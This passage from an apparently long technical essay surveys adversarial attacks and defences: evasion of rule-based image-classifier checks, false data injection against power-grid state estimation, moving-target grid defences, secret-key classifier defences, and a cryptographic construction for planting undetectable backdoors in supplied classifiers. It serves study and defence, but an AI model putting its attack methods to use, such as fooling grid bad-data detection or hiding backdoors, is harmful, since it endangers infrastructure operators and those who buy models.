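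Making the similarity check stricter also causes more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of ordinary pictures that it wrongly refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. For a service that receives a million ordinary pictures a day, that is 7,000 more refusals. Every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect, and argue that the trade-off with false alarms is fundamental.

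Randomising the rejection threshold can even help the attacker. Suppose the defender replaces the fixed threshold of 0.3 with a random one between 0.2 and 0.4, chosen afresh for each query. A fake with a constraint loss of 0.35, which the fixed threshold would always stop, now gets through 25% of the time. With ten attempts, the attacker has a 94% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also estimate the loss from the refusal rate, whereas a fixed threshold would give only a yes or a no. The system refuses a picture with a loss of 0.23 in 15% of attempts and one with a loss of 0.35 in 75%, so an attacker who repeats each query can tell which picture is closer to satisfying the rules.

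The defender could make the threshold depend on the picture, so that repeating a query always gives the same result, but the attacker could then change a single pixel slightly to get a new threshold. Honest users with photographs in the uncertain range would find one photograph accepted and a nearly identical one refused. Randomness may still slow an attacker who sees only labels. Sitawarin and colleagues cite studies in which adding a little random noise to the input hindered every label-only attack known at the time.

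## Physical laws as hidden structure in power grids

Research on power grids includes a step that is missing from the image studies: an attacker who learns the defender's hidden structure and then attacks with it. Grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, so their software estimates the state of the grid from meter readings. The state is a list of voltage angles, one for each junction, or bus. An angle is how far the alternating voltage at that bus runs ahead of the voltage at a reference bus. The power on a line is roughly the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. In this simplified model,

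z = Hx + noise,

where z is the list of readings and x is the state. The matrix H converts states into readings, and it depends on which buses the lines connect and on the reactance of each line. H is the operator's domain knowledge.

### A grid with three meters

Suppose three buses, A, B and C, have a line between each pair. Each line has a reactance of 1 and a meter. Let x₁ be the angle difference between A and B, and x₂ the difference between B and C. The difference between A and C is then x₁ + x₂, so the meter between A and C should always read the sum of the other two readings.

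The operator finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings z by least squares and raises an alarm if the residual is too large. The residual is the length of z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from x̂. It plays the same role as the constraint loss in the rule-based defence.

| Change to the readings | Readings | Best-fitting state | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
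| None | (2, 3, 5) | (2, 3) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 5) | (2.67, 2.67) | 0.577 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (3, 3, 6) | (3, 3) | 0 |

Real meters are noisy, so the operator has to tolerate small residuals. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.196 gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The change (1, 0, 0) then sets off the alarm almost every time, but (1, 0, 1) sets it off no more often than unaltered readings do.

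Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that the same holds for every change of the form Hc, where c is any false shift in the state. Adding Hc to the readings moves the best-fitting state from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. The altered readings describe a different grid state that is just as consistent with H.

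The attacker must know the grid's layout. Liu and colleagues, who published a first version of the result in 2009, considered that a strong requirement. The layout changes with maintenance and equipment faults, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also be able to alter meter readings, and experienced operators might notice that something is wrong.

### Estimating the space instead of the matrix

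Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014), in *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation*, show that an attacker can attack without knowing H. In the three-meter grid, all noiseless readings lie on one plane, and any two that aren't multiples of each other determine it. With the readings (2, 3, 5) and (4, 1, 5), adding −0.1 times the first to 0.3 times the second gives (1, 0, 1), the change that left no residual. The calculation uses no reactances and no map of the lines.

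For a larger grid with n state variables, let U be a matrix whose n columns span the same space as the columns of H. Then H = UB for some invertible matrix B, so Hc = Uv with v = Bc. U and H therefore give the same set of unseen changes, but an attacker who knows U and not B cannot tell which false state a given change produces.

Noise pushes readings slightly off the space, but their variation still reveals it. If states and noise vary independently, the covariance matrix of the readings, which records how they vary together, is

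Σ_z = HΣ_xHᵀ + σ²I,

where Σ_x is the covariance of the states and σ² is the variance of the noise. In the three-meter grid, let x₁ and x₂ vary independently with a variance of 1, and let σ² be 0.01. The readings then have variances of 3.01 and 1.01 along two directions in the plane, but only 0.01 perpendicular to it, so the plane is easy to find.

This works only if the noise is small compared with the ordinary variation in the readings and H stays the same while the attacker collects them. The state must also vary in every direction. If x₁ and x₂ always rose and fell together, the readings would lie on a line, and the attacker could not learn the rest of the plane.

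Kim and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 buses. They compared three attackers. One knew H, one had 1,000 sets of readings from all the meters, and one had 1,000 sets from only some of the meters (about 2% of them on the 118-bus grid). All three distorted the operator's estimate by about the same amount.

The attackers could alter the same meters and differed only in how they got the structure, so having to learn it from meter readings put the attacker at almost no disadvantage.

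The simulated conditions favoured the learner. The noise was only about 0.5% of the signal, and each set of readings came from an independently drawn state, whereas real readings taken seconds apart are nearly identical and add less information. The attacker with partial readings also needed some knowledge of the local layout to know which meters would suffice. Kim and colleagues reported the error in the operator's final estimate after the software had removed suspicious readings, but not how often the alarm went off.

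### When the space is curved

The linear model is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warn that it becomes less accurate for large grids. In the full model, the possible readings form a curved surface. For example, if a state x produces the readings x and x², moving the state from 1 to 2 changes the readings by (1, 3), but moving it from 2 to 3 changes them by (1, 5). A change that fits the surface in one state leaves a residual in another, so the attacker has to know the current state as well as the surface.

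Kim and colleagues designed their attacks with the linear model but simulated the grid with the nonlinear one, and the attacks still worked. They kept the total change to at most 8% of the total size of the readings, and the linear model closely approximates the nonlinear one when changes are small.

More recent attacks learn the curved surface itself. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The compressed version has as many numbers as the grid has state variables, which forces the network to keep only the information needed to reproduce valid readings. According to *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026), however, earlier methods that learn from readings typically find only a small subset of the unseen changes. This matters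 less to an attacker who needs only one such change than to one who wants to produce a particular false state.

### Changing the grid so that the knowledge goes stale

The operator can respond by changing H. Some transmission lines have devices, installed mainly to control power flows, that can adjust the line's reactance. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the general approach as making controlled changes, periodically or in response to events, that invalidate what attackers know.

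In the three-meter grid, raising the reactance of the line from B to C by 25% makes the third reading equal the first plus 1.25 times the second. An attacker who still relies on the old plane might add (0, 1, 1), which used to leave no residual and now leaves 0.13. With the noise and threshold used earlier, the alarm would catch this attack about 26% of the time. Adding (1, 0, 1) still leaves no residual. Raising all three reactances by 25% would expose neither attack, because the third reading would again be the sum of the other two.

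Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, found the same weakness in a four-bus grid. They changed the reactance of one line at a time by 20% and tried two old attacks. Each of the four changes exposed one attack and missed the other completely. On the 14-bus grid, they tried 500 small random changes of the type earlier researchers had proposed. They counted an old attack as exposed if the alarm had at least a 90% chance of catching it. Fewer than 10% of the random changes exposed nine-tenths of the old attacks.

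They therefore chose changes that turn the new space of readings as far as possible from the old one. With the largest turn they report, 97% of old attacks had a more than 95% chance of triggering the alarm. But larger changes also make the grid more expensive to run. For one evening hour, raising the share of exposed attacks from 80% to 90% increased the extra generation cost from 0.96% to 2.31%.

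Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the defence's added cost to an insurance premium. Earlier work had estimated that an undetected attack could raise generation costs by up to 28% and also trip transmission lines. If we take the 28% figure and leave out the tripped lines, a premium of 2.31% of generation costs would be worth paying if such attacks would otherwise be under way more than about a twelfth of the time.

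The 97% figure is for randomly drawn attacks and doesn't mean that the defence covers nearly all possible attacks. The simulated grid had 13 independent voltage angles but only six lines with adjustable reactances. Adjusting six lines puts at most six conditions on an old attack, so a family of attacks with at least seven dimensions goes undetected whatever the settings. Random attacks almost never belong to this family, but an attacker who knew which lines were adjustable could look for one that did.

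The attacker can also relearn the structure after each change. Lakshminarayana and Yau estimate that this takes 500 to 1,000 sets of readings for the 14-bus grid, taken 5 to 10 seconds apart, and conclude that hourly changes might be frequent enough. Their figures imply 42 minutes to 2.8 hours, so the fastest attacker would finish before the next change. However, they consider this spacing optimistic for the attacker, since readings so close together may be too similar to be informative.

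*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) compares seven ways of choosing the changes. Xiao and Weng's own method trains a generative model on good solutions from a later version of Lakshminarayana and Yau's method, and the model proposes several different changes for the same conditions. The table shows four of the seven, with the alarm set to give 5% false alarms. The attackers in these tests still used the structure from before the change.

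| Method | Attacks detected, 118 buses | Extra cost per hour, 118 buses | Attacks detected, 300 buses | Extra cost per hour, 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later version of Lakshminarayana and Yau's method | 95.7% | $5,300 | 94.1% | $18,600 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.3% | $7,600 | 84.6% | $23,400 |
| Simpler generative model | 78.1% | $10,200 | 74.9% | $30,800 |
| Xiao and Weng's generative model | 98.5% | $1,700 | 97.3% | $5,400 |

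Xiao and Weng then gave the attacker readings collected across many changes. Detection fell as the readings accumulated. It fell fastest with the older method, which tends to choose nearly the same change under similar conditions, and much more slowly when the operator picked at random from five changes proposed by the new model. The attacker trained one autoencoder on all the readings together. Sorting them by grid setting first might have strengthened the attack, and Xiao and Weng leave attackers who recognise recurring settings to future work.

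### What image classifiers share with the grid

An attacker could easily find a substitute for H because the grid model was linear, the readings were visible and the structure was fixed. A classifier with logical rules shares the fixed structure, and usually keeps it for much longer than a grid does, because its weights and rules change only when the owner retrains the network or edits the rule file. Retraining would make an attacker's substitute model less accurate, much as a new reactance makes the plane fitted to old readings less accurate, but "every cat is an animal" would still be true and just as easy to guess.

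An attacker who changes pictures to fool a classifier sees only the scores the system returns, which may be all of them or, on ANIMALS, at most seven of the 33. Changing a picture can alter all 33 scores at once, including the hidden ones. The attacker who observed only 2% of the power grid's meters was not in a worse position, because that attacker altered only readings they could see.

In the linear model of a grid, adding or averaging valid readings gives valid readings, so a few examples determine all the others. Logical rules mostly lack this property. In the earlier four-class example, a perfectly classified cat scores 1 for "cat" and "animal" and 0 for the other two classes, and a perfectly classified motorbike has the reverse scores. Both have a constraint loss of zero, but their average, with all four scores at 0.5, has a loss of 0.81. An attacker therefore can't find the permitted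 scores by fitting a plane to examples, and has to work out which combinations of classes occur, as Valiant's method does.

A grid attacker who controls a meter can also write any number into the data that the operator checks, so a structure they know is easy to satisfy. An attacker of an image classifier can influence the scores only by changing pixels, and may fail even with a complete list of the rules.

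## Whether domain knowledge can serve as a secret

Melacci and colleagues expected that many attackers would lack the rules, which would make their defence stronger in practice than its white-box results suggest. The argument for relying on this has three premises:

1. The attacker doesn't have the rules.
2. The attacker can't infer them at an affordable cost.
3. The check catches attacks made without them.

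If all three premises are true, the 98.3% accuracy under black-box attack on ANIMALS is a fair guide to how the defence would perform in use. Melacci and colleagues assert the first, leave the second open, and offer their black-box tests as evidence for the third.

### Where the rules came from

The first premise is weak for all three datasets, because the rules were public or nearly public. Melacci and colleagues cite *Lisp*, a 1986 programming textbook by Winston and Horn, for the ANIMALS rules.

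The CIFAR-100 rules restate the label hierarchy that comes with the dataset, so a short program could generate them from the list of labels. The PASCAL-Part rules specify which parts belong to which objects, which most people already know.

The defender's best reply is that an attacker who knows these facts still doesn't know which ones the defender checks, how much weight each has, or what the hidden auxiliary classes are. The first two unknowns offer little protection, because an attacker can try to satisfy every plausible rule. The hidden classes are a better secret, since the attacker needs their names to train a substitute model on them. But on ANIMALS, anyone who finds the rules also learns the names, because hair, hooves, long legs and the other features appear in the rules.

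Melacci and colleagues describe this sort of rule as knowledge that a person develops through experience with the task, so experienced attackers can develop it too.

The first premise is more plausible when the knowledge is proprietary. Suppose a bank has learned from its own records that genuine refunds almost always go to accounts more than 45 days old. This rule is not in any textbook, and a thief cannot see the records. But the thief may know that banks distrust new accounts, and waiting a year before using an account would satisfy the rule whether the limit was 45 days or 300. Even a private rule therefore protects the bank only if a cautious guess at it is hard to satisfy.

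### Whether the attacker needs the rules

The second premise fails in some settings. Valiant's method recovers rules from labelled examples, an attacker can copy the scores of a real photograph without learning any rules, and attackers in simulated power grids found the structure they needed in meter readings. The defender can fairly reply that the literature contains no successful attack of this kind on a system like the one for ANIMALS, where 26 of the 33 scores are hidden and the attacker has to work through a substitute. Queries alone also look like a poor way to learn such rules. But the lack of a successful attack may only mean that nobody has tried.

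The published results contradict the third premise most directly. APGD-CE, which used neither the rules nor the target's weights, reduced the full defence's accuracy on ANIMALS to 82.2%. More than one in six altered photographs therefore got a wrong answer past the check, even though everything the defender wanted to keep secret was still secret. The defender can still make the weaker claim that the check stops most attacks by people who don't know the rules. The data support this claim for ANIMALS, but it is not enough to justify ignoring the white-box results.

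### What makes a good key

Cryptographers assume that an opponent will learn how a system works. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore requires the system to stay secure even when everything except its key is public. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) applied this principle to image classifiers in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. They summarise it as the idea that a system is safer the fewer secrets it contains.

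A good key is random, so knowing about the world doesn't help anyone guess it. A 64-bit key also has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it. The table compares such a key with a fact about animals and with the imaginary bank's rule.

| | Random 64-bit key | "Every cat is an animal" | The bank's 45-day rule |
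|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | a random draw | the world | the bank's records |
| Possibilities to consider | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | four two-class rules for this pair | perhaps a few hundred limits |
| Can public data reveal it? | no | yes | probably not |
| After a leak | draw a new key | it stays true | change the limit a little |

Taran and colleagues add that each system should have its own key, and that the secret should be independent of the data, so that nobody can learn it from the training set. Domain rules can't meet the second requirement, because a rule can help spot unusual photographs only if ordinary ones obey it.

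The defender's rules for ANIMALS aren't necessarily harder to guess than a 64-bit key, even though the possible rule sets far outnumber such keys. Most of those sets contain false rules, which a defender has no reason to use, and the attacker doesn't have to find the exact set.

*SpanKey* (2026) shows how even an unlimited number of possible keys can give little protection. It describes a network that should work only for users with a valid key, which is a combination of a few fixed patterns. Any combination worked, so an attacker who knew the patterns did not need to find a particular user's key. In a test on handwritten digits with eight patterns, such an attacker got 99.2% accuracy with one random combination, compared with 18.3% with no key. Searching through 300 combinations raised this only to 99.3%.

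True rules have the same weakness. Suppose a defender writes down 1,000 true rules and secretly picks 16 at random to check. There are about 4 × 10³⁴ possible selections, but a fake that satisfies all 1,000 rules passes whichever 16 are checked. Making such a fake is harder than satisfying 16 known rules, so the secret selection forces the attacker to do more work, but the defender could achieve the same effect without a secret by checking all 1,000.

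*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) considers an attacker who knows everything about a detector except a fixed secret string of bits. The attacker treats the string as random and designs an attack that does well on average over many guesses. This forces compromises, because an input that works against the detector with one string may fail with another. If the secret is instead a set of true rules about the domain, an attacker who averages over possible sets faces no such conflict, because a real photograph satisfies them all.

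A key can also be easy to replace, unlike a fact about the domain, such as that cats are animals. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) protects a network's weights by rearranging and rescaling them according to a key, which takes up less than a megabyte for the networks tested. The owner can replace the key without retraining by restoring the original arrangement and applying a new one. The system then refuses to load copies that carry the old key's version number.

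### Defences that use a random key

Taran and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every picture in a secret order, the key, before passing them to the network, in both training and use. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so the number of possible orders has more than 1,900 digits. On handwritten digits, the error rate under attack was 92–100% for an ordinary network and 9–18% for one that used the key. On pictures of clothes, the key reduced the error rate under attack from 61–100% to 12–28%. The network with the key made slightly more mistakes on unaltered pictures, with an error rate of about 11% instead of 8% for the clothes.

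The attacks seem to have been prepared on an ordinary network and then tested on the keyed one. Most of them looked for the smallest change that would fool the network, and such changes often fail on any other network. Some of the improvement might therefore have appeared even without a key.

Shuffling a whole picture also destroys the local patterns that networks rely on. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, report that such shuffling lowers accuracy on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 65.2%. They instead transformed small blocks of pixels, using the same key for every block. Their attacker knew the method and the weights but not the key, and had to make one up. With blocks of four by four pixels, their best method was 92.3% accurate on ordinary photographs and 91.5% accurate under projected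 gradient descent. A network trained with a fast form of adversarial training scored 83.8% and 46.4% on the same two tests.

Bit Flipping, one of the simpler methods, inverts half of the colour values in each block, and the key sets which half. The block size determines the number of possible keys. The table shows how often projected gradient descent succeeded when it could change each value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

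| Block size | Possible keys | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 pixels | 924 | 95.3% | 9.6% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | about 3 × 10¹³ | 93.4% | 4.6% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | about 10⁵⁷ | 91.5% | 84.3% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | about 10²³⁰ | 92.7% | 99.0% |

The two versions with the most keys were by far the weakest. Attacks computed with the wrong key still worked on them, so the attacker didn't need the right one. The version with 924 keys resisted the same attack well, but an attacker with the weights could try every key. The right one would be easy to recognise, because the network labels ordinary photographs correctly only when they are in the form it was trained on. The test therefore measured how well an attack carries over from one key to another, and gave little evidence of how hard the key is to find.

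Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way around the key that involves no guessing. Call the secret transformation t and the network behind it f, so the system computes f(t(x)). The attacker has the weights of f and labelled pictures, but can't compute t. The attack has two steps:

1. Keep f fixed and train a new network, h, to stand in for t, by adjusting h until f(h(x)) gives the right labels on the training pictures.
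2. Run an ordinary gradient attack on f(h(x)) and use the resulting pictures against the real system.

The stand-in only has to turn pictures into something that f classifies correctly, so it doesn't have to reproduce the secret transformation. According to Rusu and colleagues, this attack invalidated an existing key-based defence, apparently the block-wise shuffling of AprilPyone and Kiya, who had written that nobody could extract the key from the training data or the model. The attack doesn't involve extracting it. Taran and colleagues had foreseen a bypass of this type, but they assumed that the attacker would see only the system's final answers.

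Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence. It fits a tiny neural network to each picture and gives the classifier that network's internal activity instead of the pixels. A 64-bit key sets the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. The defence hindered most of the standard attacks they tried and some of the transfer and adaptive ones. The bypass found more adversarial examples than the other attacks did. Rusu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the defence is robust.

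More recent work in neighbouring fields also favours fresh randomness over a fixed rule. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests a defence that uses a fixed, public rule to disturb the data of attackers who learn secrets from a chip's power use. When the attackers trained one of their models on disturbed data, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper calls such a rule "obfuscation rather than a robust defense" and predicts that a new secret pattern for each use would resist attacks better.

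A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks a text as a particular model's output, and a forger tries to produce the same pattern in other text. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) reports that choosing among several keys at random lowered forgers' success by 20 to 35 percentage points, compared with a method that accepted a match with any key.

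### Hidden structure that queries can't reveal

Some secrets provably stay hidden after any feasible number of queries. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show this for a backdoor that a dishonest supplier hides in a classifier trained for someone else. In their example, a bank orders a loan-approval classifier, and the supplier uses the backdoor to sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

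The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. In outline, the supplier proceeds as follows:

1. Train an honest classifier.
2. Add a step that reads the least significant digits of each application as a signature on the rest.
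3. If the signature is valid, reverse the classifier's answer. Otherwise, leave the answer alone.
4. To get a customer approved, sign the application and write the signature into those digits.

The bank can test the classifier on as many applications as it likes. If only one in 2¹²⁸ patterns of final digits is a valid signature, a bank that tried a billion random patterns per second for a billion years would have less than one chance in a trillion of finding one. The cryptographic assumption is that no feasible method does much better than guessing.

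A backdoor is "black-box undetectable" if any efficient algorithm that can only send queries has at most a negligible chance of finding an input on which the backdoored classifier and the honest one differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that someone who has seen backdoored inputs still can't make a new one. For certain simple types of network, they hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

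A defender's rules cannot be as safe from queries as the backdoor is. The backdoor stays hidden because ordinary inputs never trigger it. According to the paper, backdoored inputs must have "vanishing density" in the data. A detector whose rules applied only to such rare inputs would never catch anything. To be useful, the rules have to affect inputs that attackers send, and each refusal then gives the attacker some information.

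An attacker without the secret key must find one of an extremely small set of inputs to use the backdoor, but getting past the rules only requires staying within a large set of permitted outputs. Every accepted photograph provides an example of a permitted output.

Finally, the proof depends on a long random key. An attacker can list or guess short, meaningful rules and test them against labelled data, and the difficulty of forging signatures doesn't show how difficult this is. A defender could add a signature scheme to a classifier, for instance by accepting only photographs signed by trusted cameras, but the protection would then come from the cameras' keys. The scheme would also exclude anyone with an ordinary camera.

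The same result implies a risk for defenders who buy their models. If a perfectly robust training method existed, a dishonest supplier could use the construction to deliver a classifier with an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test would distinguish it from the robust one.

### What secrecy is still worth

Taran and colleagues argue that white-box attacks have limited practical interest. They say that companies often run their classifiers on protected servers or special chips, where outsiders see only the answers, and that every secure system keeps something secret. Both points are reasonable, but the need for a secret key doesn't show that a well-known fact can serve as one.

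Rusu and colleagues write that a defender can either make a classifier insensitive to small changes in its input or make the harmful changes hard to find. Citing theoretical work by Garg and colleagues, they consider the second approach sound in principle, as it is in cryptography, even though harmful changes still exist. On this view, a rule-based defence can work without keeping its rules secret for ever, as long as it makes attacks cost more than they earn.

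The ANIMALS results partly support this view, since the black-box MKA attack fooled the full defence on only 1.7% of photographs. Many real attackers may be no better prepared. But APGD-CE fooled it on ten times as many in the same black-box setting, and anyone can download it, so using the better attack takes little extra effort.

A secret raises an attacker's costs for longer if the defender can replace it. Suppose that working out the rules costs $10,000 and each successful fake earns $5. An attacker who plans 100 fakes would lose money. One who plans 100,000 would spend only 10 cents per fake on working out the rules, and anyone who got the list from that attacker would spend nothing. If the defender could change the secret after every 1,000 fakes, the attacker would keep spending $10 per fake and would always lose money. The imaginary bank could do this to some extent by changing its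 limits and adding rules as fraud changes, but a defender whose rules describe cats and motorbikes can't.

Keeping the rules private may still be worthwhile if the defender has first tested the system against an attacker who knows them. On ANIMALS, that means planning for an accuracy of 60.7% or less at the tested perturbation size, and not relying on secrecy to raise it. Secrecy may add little accuracy if the attacker already has the weights.

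Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistaken rules. If the file wrongly says that feathers imply a mammal, a user whose albatross photographs keep being refused can't find out why. A bank customer whose refund is blocked by a mistaken rule has the same problem, with more at stake.
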